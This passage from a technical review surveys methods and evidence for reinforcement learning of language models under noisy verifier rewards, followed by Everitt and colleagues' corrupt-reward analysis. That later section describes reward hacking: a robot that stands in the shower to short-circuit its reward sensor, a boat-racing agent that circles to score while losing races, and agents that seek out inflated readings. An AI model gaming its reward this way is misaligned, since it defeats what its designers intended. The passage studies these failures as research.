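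*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* removes the need for exact repeats. It divides the reward range into intervals and trains a neural network, the reward critic, to estimate the probability that the observed reward falls into each one, given the state, the action and the next state. The system treats the most probable interval as the true one and shifts the observed reward by the distance from its own interval to that one. If the intervals have width 1 and the most probable one runs from 2 to 3, an observed reward of 0.3 becomes 2.3. The critic makes similar predictions for similar situations, so it can pool observations from states that the agent visits only once.

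The training loss gives more weight to an observation the further it lies from the predicted interval. High rewards are rare early in training, so they tend to have little effect on an ordinary classification loss. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average score was 2,127 with the weighted loss and 852 with the ordinary one.

This first version requires the reward range and the number of intervals in the noise as inputs. A second version estimates both. To estimate the number of intervals, it trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and compares their losses. The losses rise until the number of intervals matches that of the noise, then level off. It estimates the range from the 1st and 99th percentiles of recent rewards.

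The tests covered 48 settings, combining four simulated robots, three interval counts and four noise levels. Each version of the critic performed best, or within 5 per cent of the best, in 44 of them. The best existing method did so in about a quarter. Surrogate rewards computed from the true matrix did worse than uncorrected PPO on two of the robots. One likely reason is that the surrogate depends only on the observed reward, while the critic also uses what it has learned about the situation. Another is that these tests left a scaling constant at 1, whereas Wang and colleagues set it separately for each task.

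The critic, like the vote, works only if the true level is the most common reading. It would therefore fail on the three-level example, where inverting a known matrix succeeds.

### Why GRPO cancels the surrogate

Standard GRPO, the usual method for language models, cancels the effect of the surrogate reward. Subtracting the average removes any constant that a correction adds, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor that it multiplies by. In the earlier group of eight answers with two acceptances, the weights were +1.73 and −0.58. With both error rates at 0.1, the surrogate rewards are 1.125 for the two accepted answers and −0.125 for the other six. Their average is 0.1875 and their standard deviation is 0.541, so the weights are again +1.73 and −0.58.

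Two groups of researchers have adapted the correction to get round this. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, no longer divide by the standard deviation of the current group. Their "backward" correction uses the surrogate reward, (observed reward − FPR) / J, and subtracts the average of the other answers in the group. Their "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives an accepted answer the weight FNR and a rejected answer the weight FNR − 1. The average weight of a correct answer is then

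(1 − FNR) × FNR + FNR × (FNR − 1) = 0

and the average weight of an incorrect one works out to −J. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8, and their averages are 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for incorrect ones. Making incorrect answers less likely makes correct ones more likely. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected adjustment equals J times the adjustment that true rewards would produce.

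However, the uncorrected reward has the same property. The forward weight is the observed reward minus the constant 1 − FNR, and subtracting a constant does not change the expected policy gradient. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant still matters in practice, because training uses small batches, limits how far each update can change the policy, and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point.

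### Estimating the false negative rate through appeals

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate (FNR) during training. A rule-based checker scores every answer, and a small language model called TinyV re-examines a random tenth of the answers it rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and TinyV overturns 10 of the roughly 60 rejections it re-examines. The estimated number of false negatives is then 10 × 10 = 100, and the FNR is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.20. This assumes every accepted answer is correct, which is plausible for a strict rule-based checker but not for a language model judge. A running average smooths the estimate across updates.

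The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. In the "appeals" column, answers whose rejections were overturned earn a reward, but the weights stay uncorrected.

| Model | Rule-based checker | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
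| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. When models had eight attempts per question and any success counted, two of the four did slightly worse with the correction than with the checker alone.

Cai and colleagues also tested the corrections with deliberately wrong error rates, using artificial noise. The backward correction performed worse when the supplied rates were too high, because dividing by a J that is too small inflates the rewards. The forward correction, which involves no division, was much less sensitive to wrong rates.

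In another test, the artificial errors depended on the format of the answer. The FPR was 0.20 throughout, while the FNR was 0.05 for standard formats and 0.45 for others such as decimals. The same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. Ordinary GRPO training lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2 and the forward correction to 31.9. This gap of about 14 points probably arose because the corrected runs no longer divided by the group's standard deviation. Knowledge of the error rates cannot explain it, since the backward reward is still the observed reward multiplied by one constant and shifted by another.

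### Noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) starts from Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Random flips shrink the expected Dr. GRPO adjustment by the factor J, and the surrogate reward restores its size. In the paper's notation, ρ⁺ is the false positive rate, so its plus sign means the opposite of the one in e₊.

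Before training, they set aside 20 per cent of the training data to measure the error rates. They spoil half of the correct solutions in this set, by changing numbers in mathematical answers or adding bugs to programs, and count how often the reward model accepts a spoiled solution or rejects a correct one. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gives 747 solutions of each kind, and their bound puts the estimated J within about 0.11 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. The bound covers only sampling error. A changed number may be easier or harder to detect than a language model's own mistakes, so the FPR during training can differ from the measured one.

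They first tested the method with artificial flips at known rates. The table shows GSM8K accuracy (%) without and with the correction.

| FPR, FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.80 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 60.1 → 70.6 |
| 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 71.0 |
| 0.20, 0.30 | 0.50 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 53.0 → 68.5 |
| 0.30, 0.40 | 0.30 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 50.2 → 54.7 |
| 0.40, 0.50 | 0.10 | 48.4 → 56.3 | 35.0 → 38.5 |

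With true rewards, Qwen reached 74.3 per cent and Llama 65.7. Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with true ones in three of the five settings. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which helps the model generalise to new problems. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every weight by 1/J, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and this could be a simpler explanation. Multiplying that penalty by J would shift the balance in the same way, without any surrogate reward. Tuning the penalty in the uncorrected runs would show how much of the gain comes from this balance.

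For standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues still divide, but by an estimate of what the standard deviation of the group's rewards would be without noise. They compute the variance of the surrogate rewards and subtract what the flips add, which is FNR(1 − FNR)/J² for a correct answer and FPR(1 − FPR)/J² for an incorrect one. In the group with two acceptances out of eight and both error rates at 0.1, this changes the weights from +1.73 and −0.58 to about +2.13 and −0.71. The variance estimate is unreliable in small groups and can be negative, in which case the program substitutes a small positive number.

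El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen3-0.6B with two existing reward models. With the first, accuracy was 76.5 per cent without correction, 72.8 with the surrogate reward alone and 79.1 with both the surrogate and the adjusted standard deviation. With the second, the corresponding figures were 72.4, 73.1 and 75.2. Their analysis shows that GRPO cancels the surrogate when it is used alone, so the first two figures for each reward model should be equal. They take the drop from 76.5 to 72.8 as evidence that the surrogate needs the adjustment, but this difference of 3.7 points instead suggests how much accuracy can vary between runs for unrelated reasons.

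Several of the gains with real reward models under Dr. GRPO are no larger than that. With the same two reward models, Qwen improved by 2.3 points in both cases and Llama by 4.5 and 6.7. On programming tasks, with a reward model that had an FPR of 0.53 and an FNR of 0.23, accuracy rose from 9.0 to 10.5 per cent for Qwen and from 8.6 to 8.7 for Llama. Still, the correction did better in all 22 of the main Dr. GRPO comparisons, including six with larger models on harder mathematics problems, and chance variation between runs would be very unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

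## What random reward noise does to training

Most developers train on a verifier's verdicts without any of these corrections. Rad and colleagues analyzed how random flips in those verdicts affect a language model trained with GRPO. They found that the sign of Youden's index J determines whether the noise only slows learning or also changes where it ends.

### An equation for the share of bad answers

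Take a single prompt, and let p be the probability that the model answers it incorrectly. In the simplest version, the model controls p through one number z, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so raising z makes bad answers more likely. Each sampled answer moves z by its GRPO weight times the derivative of that answer's log-probability, which is 1 − p for a bad answer and −p for a good one. Bad answers turn up with probability p and good ones with probability 1 − p, so the average change in z is

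η p(1 − p)(w_bad − w_good)

Here η is the step size, and w_bad and w_good are the average weights of bad and good answers. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

change in p per step = −η [p(1 − p)]² (w_good − w_bad)

Noise enters through the weights. On average, a good answer earns J more than a bad one, and GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = (1 − FNR) − Jp is the average observed reward. The equation becomes

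change in p per step = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

Every factor after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and the model loses whatever ability it had. A model that never answers the prompt correctly (p = 1) stays at p = 1 even with a perfect verifier, because training has no correct answers to reinforce.

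The size of J affects the speed of training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with true rewards. This is only a rule of thumb, because noise also changes σ. For the detector in the running example, with J = 0.65, the equation gives 65 per cent of the speed with true rewards when the model is right half the time, but 44 per cent when it is right one time in ten.

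When J is positive and training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, noise slows p but doesn't change where it ends up given unlimited training. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and their analysis shows that it fails once a penalty is added. The penalty pulls p back towards its initial value, and p settles where this pull balances that of the reward. Noise makes J smaller, which weakens the pull of the reward, so p settles closer to its initial value and final accuracy is lower.

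### One false positive rate for all bad answers

The derivation gives every bad answer the same chance of acceptance. Rad and colleagues also analyse a version with several correct methods and several types of mistake. It predicts that training will concentrate probability on whichever correct method was most common at the start, and that the remaining mistakes will spread evenly across types. But this version still assumes that all bad answers have the same average weight, and therefore the same FPR.

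Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a model's answers are correct and the verifier accepts 85 per cent of those. Another 45 per cent of all answers contain a mistake that the verifier always rejects, and the remaining 5 per cent contain a mistake that it always accepts. The overall FPR is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 and J is 0.75, so the equation predicts steady learning. Yet a model that always makes the accepted mistake receives an average reward of 1, compared with 0.85 for a model that is always correct. If training reaches the first policy, the FPR rises to 1 and J falls to −0.15. The equation allows error rates to change over time, but it has no term for one mistake replacing the others.

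### Flipped verdicts in code generation

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped unit-test results at random, independently for each answer. They used groups of eight answers, no drift penalty and 1,410 training steps, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. The table shows the model's accuracy after training.

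| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. All the noisy runs stopped after two passes through the data, so it is unknown whether they would eventually catch up with the clean one. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the equation predicts. The predicted speed is low because J is close to zero, and it drops further as p approaches 1. Rad and colleagues suggest that the collapse speeds up because a deteriorating model writes longer answers. Answers that exceed the length limit get a reward of zero even if they were heading for a correct solution, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

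At J = 0.3, training with only false positives ended 1.4 points below training with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this gap to the last phase of training, where p shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives and 1/t otherwise, with t the number of steps. These rates would make false positives less harmful than false negatives, the opposite of what they observed.

The factor 1/σ early in training is a better candidate. At an accuracy of 12.8 per cent, a verifier with only false negatives accepts very few answers, so σ is small and each acceptance carries a large weight. J/σ is then 1.56, against 0.68 with only false positives, which would make early learning 2.3 times as fast. But the formula assumes a very large group. In groups of eight, about 73 per cent would contain no accepted answer and provide no training signal, and learning would be only about 1.25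 times as fast. This calculation treats all problems as equally hard, but it correctly predicts that early learning is faster with false negatives than with false positives. It also suggests that false negatives could be the more harmful error for a model that already answers most questions correctly.

### Evidence that models tolerate noise

The best-known evidence that training tolerates random reward noise comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using PPO with no drift penalty. Each question had a fixed probability of having the rewards for all four of its answers flipped together. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark started at about 5 per cent and peaked at 75.85 per cent with clean rewards, compared with 72.02 per cent when 40 per cent of questions were flipped (J = 0.2). Training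 collapsed when 50 per cent of questions were flipped.

A second experiment by Lv and colleagues helps explain these figures. They ignored the answers and rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to". The model still peaked at 70.21 per cent, although its reasoning later grew so long that it ran out of space before answering. So most of the rise from 5 per cent required no information about which answers were correct. Clean rewards beat the phrase rewards by 5.6 points, while rewards with 40 per cent flips beat them by 1.8. On that comparison, the noise removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking answers.

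Not every model tolerated this much noise. Qwen2.5-3B also withstood 40 per cent flips, although it learned more slowly, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero at 30 per cent. Gupta and Joshi point out that J is 0.4 in that case, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's weaker reasoning. The training algorithm may also have contributed. PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's average. If a model gets all four answers wrong and all the rewards flip, PPO can reinforce all four, while GRPO gives them zero weight. This would happen often with a model that often gets every answer wrong.

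Plesner and colleagues ran a more careful test of tolerance, training Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. When they flipped all the results for a group together, the average reward on 90 held-out problems stayed within 0.01 of the clean 0.890 at flip rates up to 20 per cent. It was 0.020 lower at 30 per cent and fell sharply from 40 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at the lower flip rates. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018. In a smaller check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, scores were 0.600 without noise and 0.603 at a flip rate of 30 per cent.

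Flipping the rewards of single answers separately did more damage than flipping those of whole groups. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, the final score was 0.863 with separate flips and 0.883 with group flips, compared with 0.884 without noise. For another model, GLM4 9B, the score was 0.835 with separate flips and 0.895 with group flips. Lv and colleagues had expected the reverse, arguing without an experiment that separate flips would only slow convergence. Plesner and colleagues used only one or two runs for the separate flips, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

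Under GRPO, there is good reason to expect whole-group flips and separate flips to affect training differently. A whole-group flip reverses every weight A, so the average weight at a flip rate f is (1 − 2f)A. With f = 0.2, the model still moves in the right direction on average, at 60 per cent of the normal strength. If all the answers are correct, a whole-group flip leaves the rewards equal, so the weights stay at zero. Separate flips can make those rewards unequal. In a group of eight correct answers scored 0 or 1, a flip rate of 10 per cent means that at least one answer is wrongly marked incorrect 57 per cent of the time. If exactly one is, it gets a weight of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. These adjustments average out over many groups, but they add variance to every update.

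### Evidence that noise is destructive

Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which tests training on wrong reference answers. Earlier researchers had built a "100 per cent incorrect" dataset from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that training on it still worked well. Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and found that 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed these answers and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on clean data, and about the same as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

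GRPO lost more than 3 points when half the labels were wrong. Five modified algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, did no better. Human annotators' errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Training on the uncorrected set lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent across five models.

The table lists the main results. The scores come from different tests, and those from Lv and colleagues are the highest reached during training, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

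| Study | Model and task | Noise | Points lost against clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, programming | Single answers, FPR 0.20, FNR 0.10 | 2.2 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, programming | Single answers, 10% flipped | 2.1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, programming | Whole groups, 30% flipped | 2.0 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Whole questions, 40% flipped | 3.8 |
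| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Whole questions, 30% flipped | Accuracy fell to 0 |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 10% of reference answers wrong | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 100% of reference answers wrong | 9.0 |

### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points when 40 per cent of questions were flipped, which looks small beside its rise of 67 points from the untrained model. Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 points with half the labels wrong, which looks large beside what clean data would have achieved.

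The kind of noise matters more at high error rates. Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of rule-based verifiers, which always give the same answer the same verdict. If a question's reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so the FNR is 1 and J for that question is −FPR. Repeating the question cannot help and can do harm, because the wrong references came from the model being trained, which is therefore likely to produce them again and be rewarded. That model saw each wrong reference three times, over three passes through the data, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new flips at every repetition. Lv and colleagues show 150 steps of 128 questions each, from a pool of 57,000, so their model probably never saw the same question twice.

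Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The results for random flips therefore did not carry over to the weaker judge. Both judges accepted over 90 per cent of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. With one run each, the experiment cannot show whether the policy exploited particular errors or received too many mistaken rewards.

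Training budget and settings explain some of the remaining differences. If noise slows learning, a run with a fixed number of steps ends with a lower score, and a drift penalty makes part of that drop permanent. The uncorrected runs of El Mansouri and colleagues had both, and some lost about 30 points. Gupta and Joshi add that these runs left out clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

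How much a model can improve without correct verdicts depends on the base model. A model that can already solve the problems but rarely formats its answers properly can improve a great deal from almost any reward that favours well-formatted output. Plesner and colleagues kept a noise-free penalty of 0.25 for answers without a code block, and they note that they cannot separate gains in formatting from gains in programming.

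### Rewards unrelated to the answer

In the limiting case, the reward is a coin flip that ignores the answer, and J = 0. Every answer then has an average GRPO weight of zero, even after division by the standard deviation, so the first update has no preferred direction. Rad and colleagues found almost no change at J = 0. Surprisingly, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that coin-flip rewards substantially improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models.

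Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two methods that follow the true policy gradient closely, RLOO and REBEL, and with PPO and GRPO, which add practical modifications such as clipping. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues conclude that the changes in performance come from the modifications rather than the rewards.

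Clipping can produce this drift because PPO and GRPO often make several updates from the same batch of answers. Clipping stops them from reinforcing a token (a word or part of a word) once its probability rises above a limit, typically 1.2 times its value at the start of the batch, and from discouraging it below another, typically 0.8 times that value. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach either limit, at 0.6 or 0.4, so the two effects roughly balance. One that starts at 0.9 can reach only the lower limit, at 0.72, because the upper one would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Below the lower limit, only updates that raise the token's probability still take effect. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely, and the model becomes more confident in what it already tended to write.

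Whether confidence improves the score depends on what the model has already learned. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's earlier training data included MATH-500 problems, and that clipping helped it retrieve memorised answers. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step calculations.

Later work suggests that clipping is only part of the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether clipping bias provides a meaningful learning signal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes occasional successful runs without clipping, and results in which scores rose whether the model became more or less confident. It also reports that Qwen2.5-Math improved when random-reward training used mathematics problems. When the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the model's score barely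 changed on MATH and fell on AMC, a set of competition problems. Practising on mathematics prompts may therefore account for some of the gain. A reward with J = 0 can evidently change a model, but whether scores rise or fall depends on the algorithm, the prompts and chance, so a rising score is weak evidence that the reward is informative.

### Adding noise on purpose

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) add noise deliberately to make use of groups whose answers all get the same reward. Such groups are common when a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Their method, reward dithering, adds a small random number with mean zero to each reward before GRPO computes the weights. On average across their tests, it matched ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps and did 4 per cent better after similar training times.

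Unlike a false positive, this noise averages to zero, so it does not favour wrong answers. In a group with both accepted and rejected answers, small noise hardly changes the weight each answer gets. But in a group of eight rejected answers, GRPO divides the noise by its own standard deviation. Noise of size 0.05 then produces weights as large as noise of size 0.005 does, and training on that group amounts to training on random rewards.

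Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit to smoother gradients and wider exploration. A toy example by Plesner and colleagues makes this somewhat plausible, because some runs with noisy rewards escaped a poor local solution that trapped the noiseless runs. But flipping verdicts separately also creates random differences within uniform groups, and it lowered scores in Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments. Since Wei and colleagues used GRPO with clipping, the drift towards likely tokens could also have contributed. Repeating the comparison with RLOO, which has no such drift, would help to separate the two explanations.

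## Why errors tied to particular states cannot be undone from observed rewards

The correction for random flips works because the same error rates apply in every state, so one confusion matrix describes the whole environment. Everitt and colleagues studied error rates that differ between states. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The error occurs every time the robot stands in the shower and nowhere else.

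### The corrupt reward MDP

A corrupt reward MDP is an ordinary MDP with a finite number of states and one extra ingredient. Each state s has a rule, C_s, that converts its true reward into the observed one:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The kitchen's rule leaves the true reward unchanged, and the shower's rule turns any true reward into 1. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it doesn't know the true rewards or the rules.

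The mathematics is the same whatever causes the mismatch. In another of the paper's examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The designers had written down a reward that differed from what they wanted, and the model treats this as corruption in the states along the loop, even though no sensor failed.

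Everitt and colleagues measure success by regret, which is the total true reward that the best policy for an environment would collect over t steps minus the total that the agent's policy collects on average. The agent's only information about its environment is that it belongs to some class of environments, and its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any environment in that class.

### Every environment has a mirror image

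Suppose the robot can spend its time baking cakes or standing in the shower. It observes a reward of 0.8 per step for baking and 1 per step for the shower. Two worlds, among others, would produce these readings:

| | True reward for baking | True reward for the shower | What the sensor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.8 | 0 | Correct in the kitchen, always reads 1 in the shower |
| World B | 0.2 | 1 | Reads 0.2 as 0.8 in the kitchen, always reads 1 in the shower |

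If the robot bakes for a share x of its time, its regret per step is 0.8(1 − x) in world A and 0.8x in world B. These add up to 0.8, so whatever the robot does, its regret is at least 0.4 in one of the worlds. The worst possible policy in either world has a regret of 0.8.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the same holds in general. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that when every true reward function and every corruption rule is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

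1. Take any environment and build its mirror image, in which the true reward of each state is 1 minus the original one. Give each state the corruption rule C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The new rule reverses the reward before applying the old rule, so the observed reward in every state is the same as before.
2. A policy can react only to what the agent observes, so it behaves identically in both environments. At every step, the two true rewards add up to 1. If the policy collects G in the original over t steps, it therefore collects t − G in the mirror image.
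3. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in the original. The highest total in the mirror image is then t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image, and these sum to M − m.
4. The larger of the two regrets is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the original environment with the largest gap between M and m makes this half of the greatest regret that any policy can have anywhere in the class.

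With more than two places to choose from, the agent's worst-case regret can be more than half the maximum. If a corruption rule can turn any true reward into any reading, then any readings are compatible with a world where one place is worth 1 and all the others are worth nothing. Among n places, there is always one where the policy spends no more than 1/n of its time, and that could be the valuable one. If the agent can reach and stay in any of 1,000 places, its worst-case regret per step is therefore about 0.999.

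### Why the surrogate reward escapes the theorem

The proof holds only if the mirror image is possible, and a known confusion matrix rules it out when the noise is class-conditional. Successes and failures trade places in the mirror image, so the detector's false positive rate becomes 1 − FNR, its false negative rate becomes 1 − FPR, and Youden's index changes from J to −J. The detector in the running example has an FPR of 0.20 and an FNR of 0.15, so its mirror image has rates of 0.85 and 0.80 and a J of −0.65. Anyone who knows the true rates, or just that J is positive, can discard the mirror image.

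Knowing a single rule for the noise that applies in every state helps to recover the true reward. Wang and colleagues explain the absence of a contradiction by the randomness of their noise, but randomness alone does not make the problem solvable. A detector that reverses every verdict is not random at all, yet the surrogate reward recovers the true reward exactly if the designer knows about the reversal (J = −1). When Wang and colleagues estimate the matrix by majority vote, they rule out the mirror image by assuming that the most frequent reading is correct.

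Errors can sometimes be corrected even when their rates vary between states. If every state's error rates are below one half, the detector errs independently at each visit, and each state's true reward never changes, then a majority vote over many visits to a state recovers its true reward without a matrix of error rates. This fails for a frozen classifier, because its error rate in any one state is either 0 or 1.

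Correction also fails when the true outcome varies by chance. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) study mislabelled data in which the probability of a flip depends on both the item and its true label. They require only that the two flip rates add up to less than 1 for every item, which in this report's terms means that J is positive everywhere. They prove that, in the worst case, the error of any method that learns only from the noisy labels has a lower bound proportional to the average noise rate, however much data it has. They also prove an upper bound of the same form for ordinary training on the noisy labels, so without clean samples or stronger assumptions, other methods can improve on it only a little in the worst case.

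A small calculation shows where the floor comes from. Suppose many episodes end with the pill hidden in the agent's hand, so they all look alike, and the detector accepts 45 per cent of them. If it rejects a fifth of successes and never accepts a failure, 56 per cent of these episodes were successes. If it accepts a fifth of failures and never rejects a success, only 31 per cent were. J is 0.8 in both cases, so even if we know J, we cannot tell from the verdicts whether most of the episodes succeeded.

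### Two misread states are enough

The no-free-lunch theorem allows every state to be corrupt, which is far more pessimistic than most designers would be. Everitt and colleagues therefore made the problem much easier by assuming that at most q states are corrupt and that the agent knows this limit. They also assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state it likes. Finally, they assumed that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

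They then considered two idealised agents. The first maximises the observed reward. The second starts with a probability for each possible environment, treats observed rewards as evidence about the true ones, and maximises the expected true reward. If it concludes that a high observed reward is probably an error, it avoids the state that produced it.

Suppose ten rooms have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are misread. The first agent settles in room 10. But the readings are also compatible with a world where room 10 is worth 0.1 and room 1 is worth 1, so this agent may lose 0.9 per step. The second agent may distrust a perfect score and prefer room 9, but the readings are also compatible with a world where room 9 is worth 0.1 and room 1 is worth 1. Whichever room an agent settles on, misreading that room and the one with the lowest reading is enough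 to make its choice the worst available. If it settles on the room with the lowest reading, no misreading is needed. With n rooms built this way, both agents have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.999 for 1,000 rooms.

The proof covers the second agent only if its starting probabilities make it strictly prefer one room after it has seen all the readings in some environment. Nearly all starting probabilities do this, but some very evenly balanced ones leave it indifferent.

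The result is a worst case in a class of environments that Everitt and colleagues constructed for the purpose, and some easy classes are solvable. The second agent also does as well as possible on average if its starting probabilities are right, and its losses come from being wrong about how errors arise. This defence doesn't help the agent that maximises observed reward, which seeks out inflated readings as the agent with the frozen classifier did.

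### Why more of the same data does not help

Repeated verdicts average out random flips because each one changes the odds that an episode was a success. In the running example, an acceptance multiplies those odds by 0.85/0.20 = 4.25 and a rejection by 0.15/0.80 ≈ 0.19.

At every step, the robot would get the same reading in world A as in world B, so even a million visits to the shower would leave its odds between the two worlds unchanged. Visiting more rooms would not help, because the readings there would also be the same in both worlds.

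Everitt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to each state being "self-observing". The agent learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where the sensor is broken, so it never gets evidence that the reading is false.

### Observing a state from somewhere else

Their first solution, which they call decoupled feedback, is to give the agent reward readings for states other than the one it is in. At each step, the agent receives the name of some state and a reading of that state's reward. For instance, a person might tell the robot the reward for showering while the robot is in the kitchen.

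Suppose two rooms each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and the sensor is unreliable in at most one of them. Each pair in the table lists the reward of room 1, then room 2, and a dash marks a reward the agent cannot observe from where it is.

| | Readings taken in room 1 | Readings taken in room 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
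| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can exclude only (1, 0), which would require both readings to be wrong, so it cannot tell whether room 2 is really better than room 1. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean the sensor had failed in both rooms, so (0, 1) must be correct.

The general condition for learning the true rewards is that the agent can observe each state's reward either from at least one state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q observations are wrong, so the correct ones, which all agree, outnumber them. If q is 1, three observing states are enough. For example, if the shower indicates a reward of 1 for showering but the kitchen and the hall both indicate 0, the robot can conclude that showering is worth 0.

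Everitt and colleagues prove that under this condition an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and that the sophisticated agent's average regret then falls to zero. Their bound on the learning time is 4D|A|²ᴰ|S|³, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| the number of states and D the expected number of steps between the two states hardest to connect. With 4 actions, 25 states and D = 10, the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps. It assumes random exploration, so a practical agent could be far quicker, but the theorem guarantees only that learning is possible.

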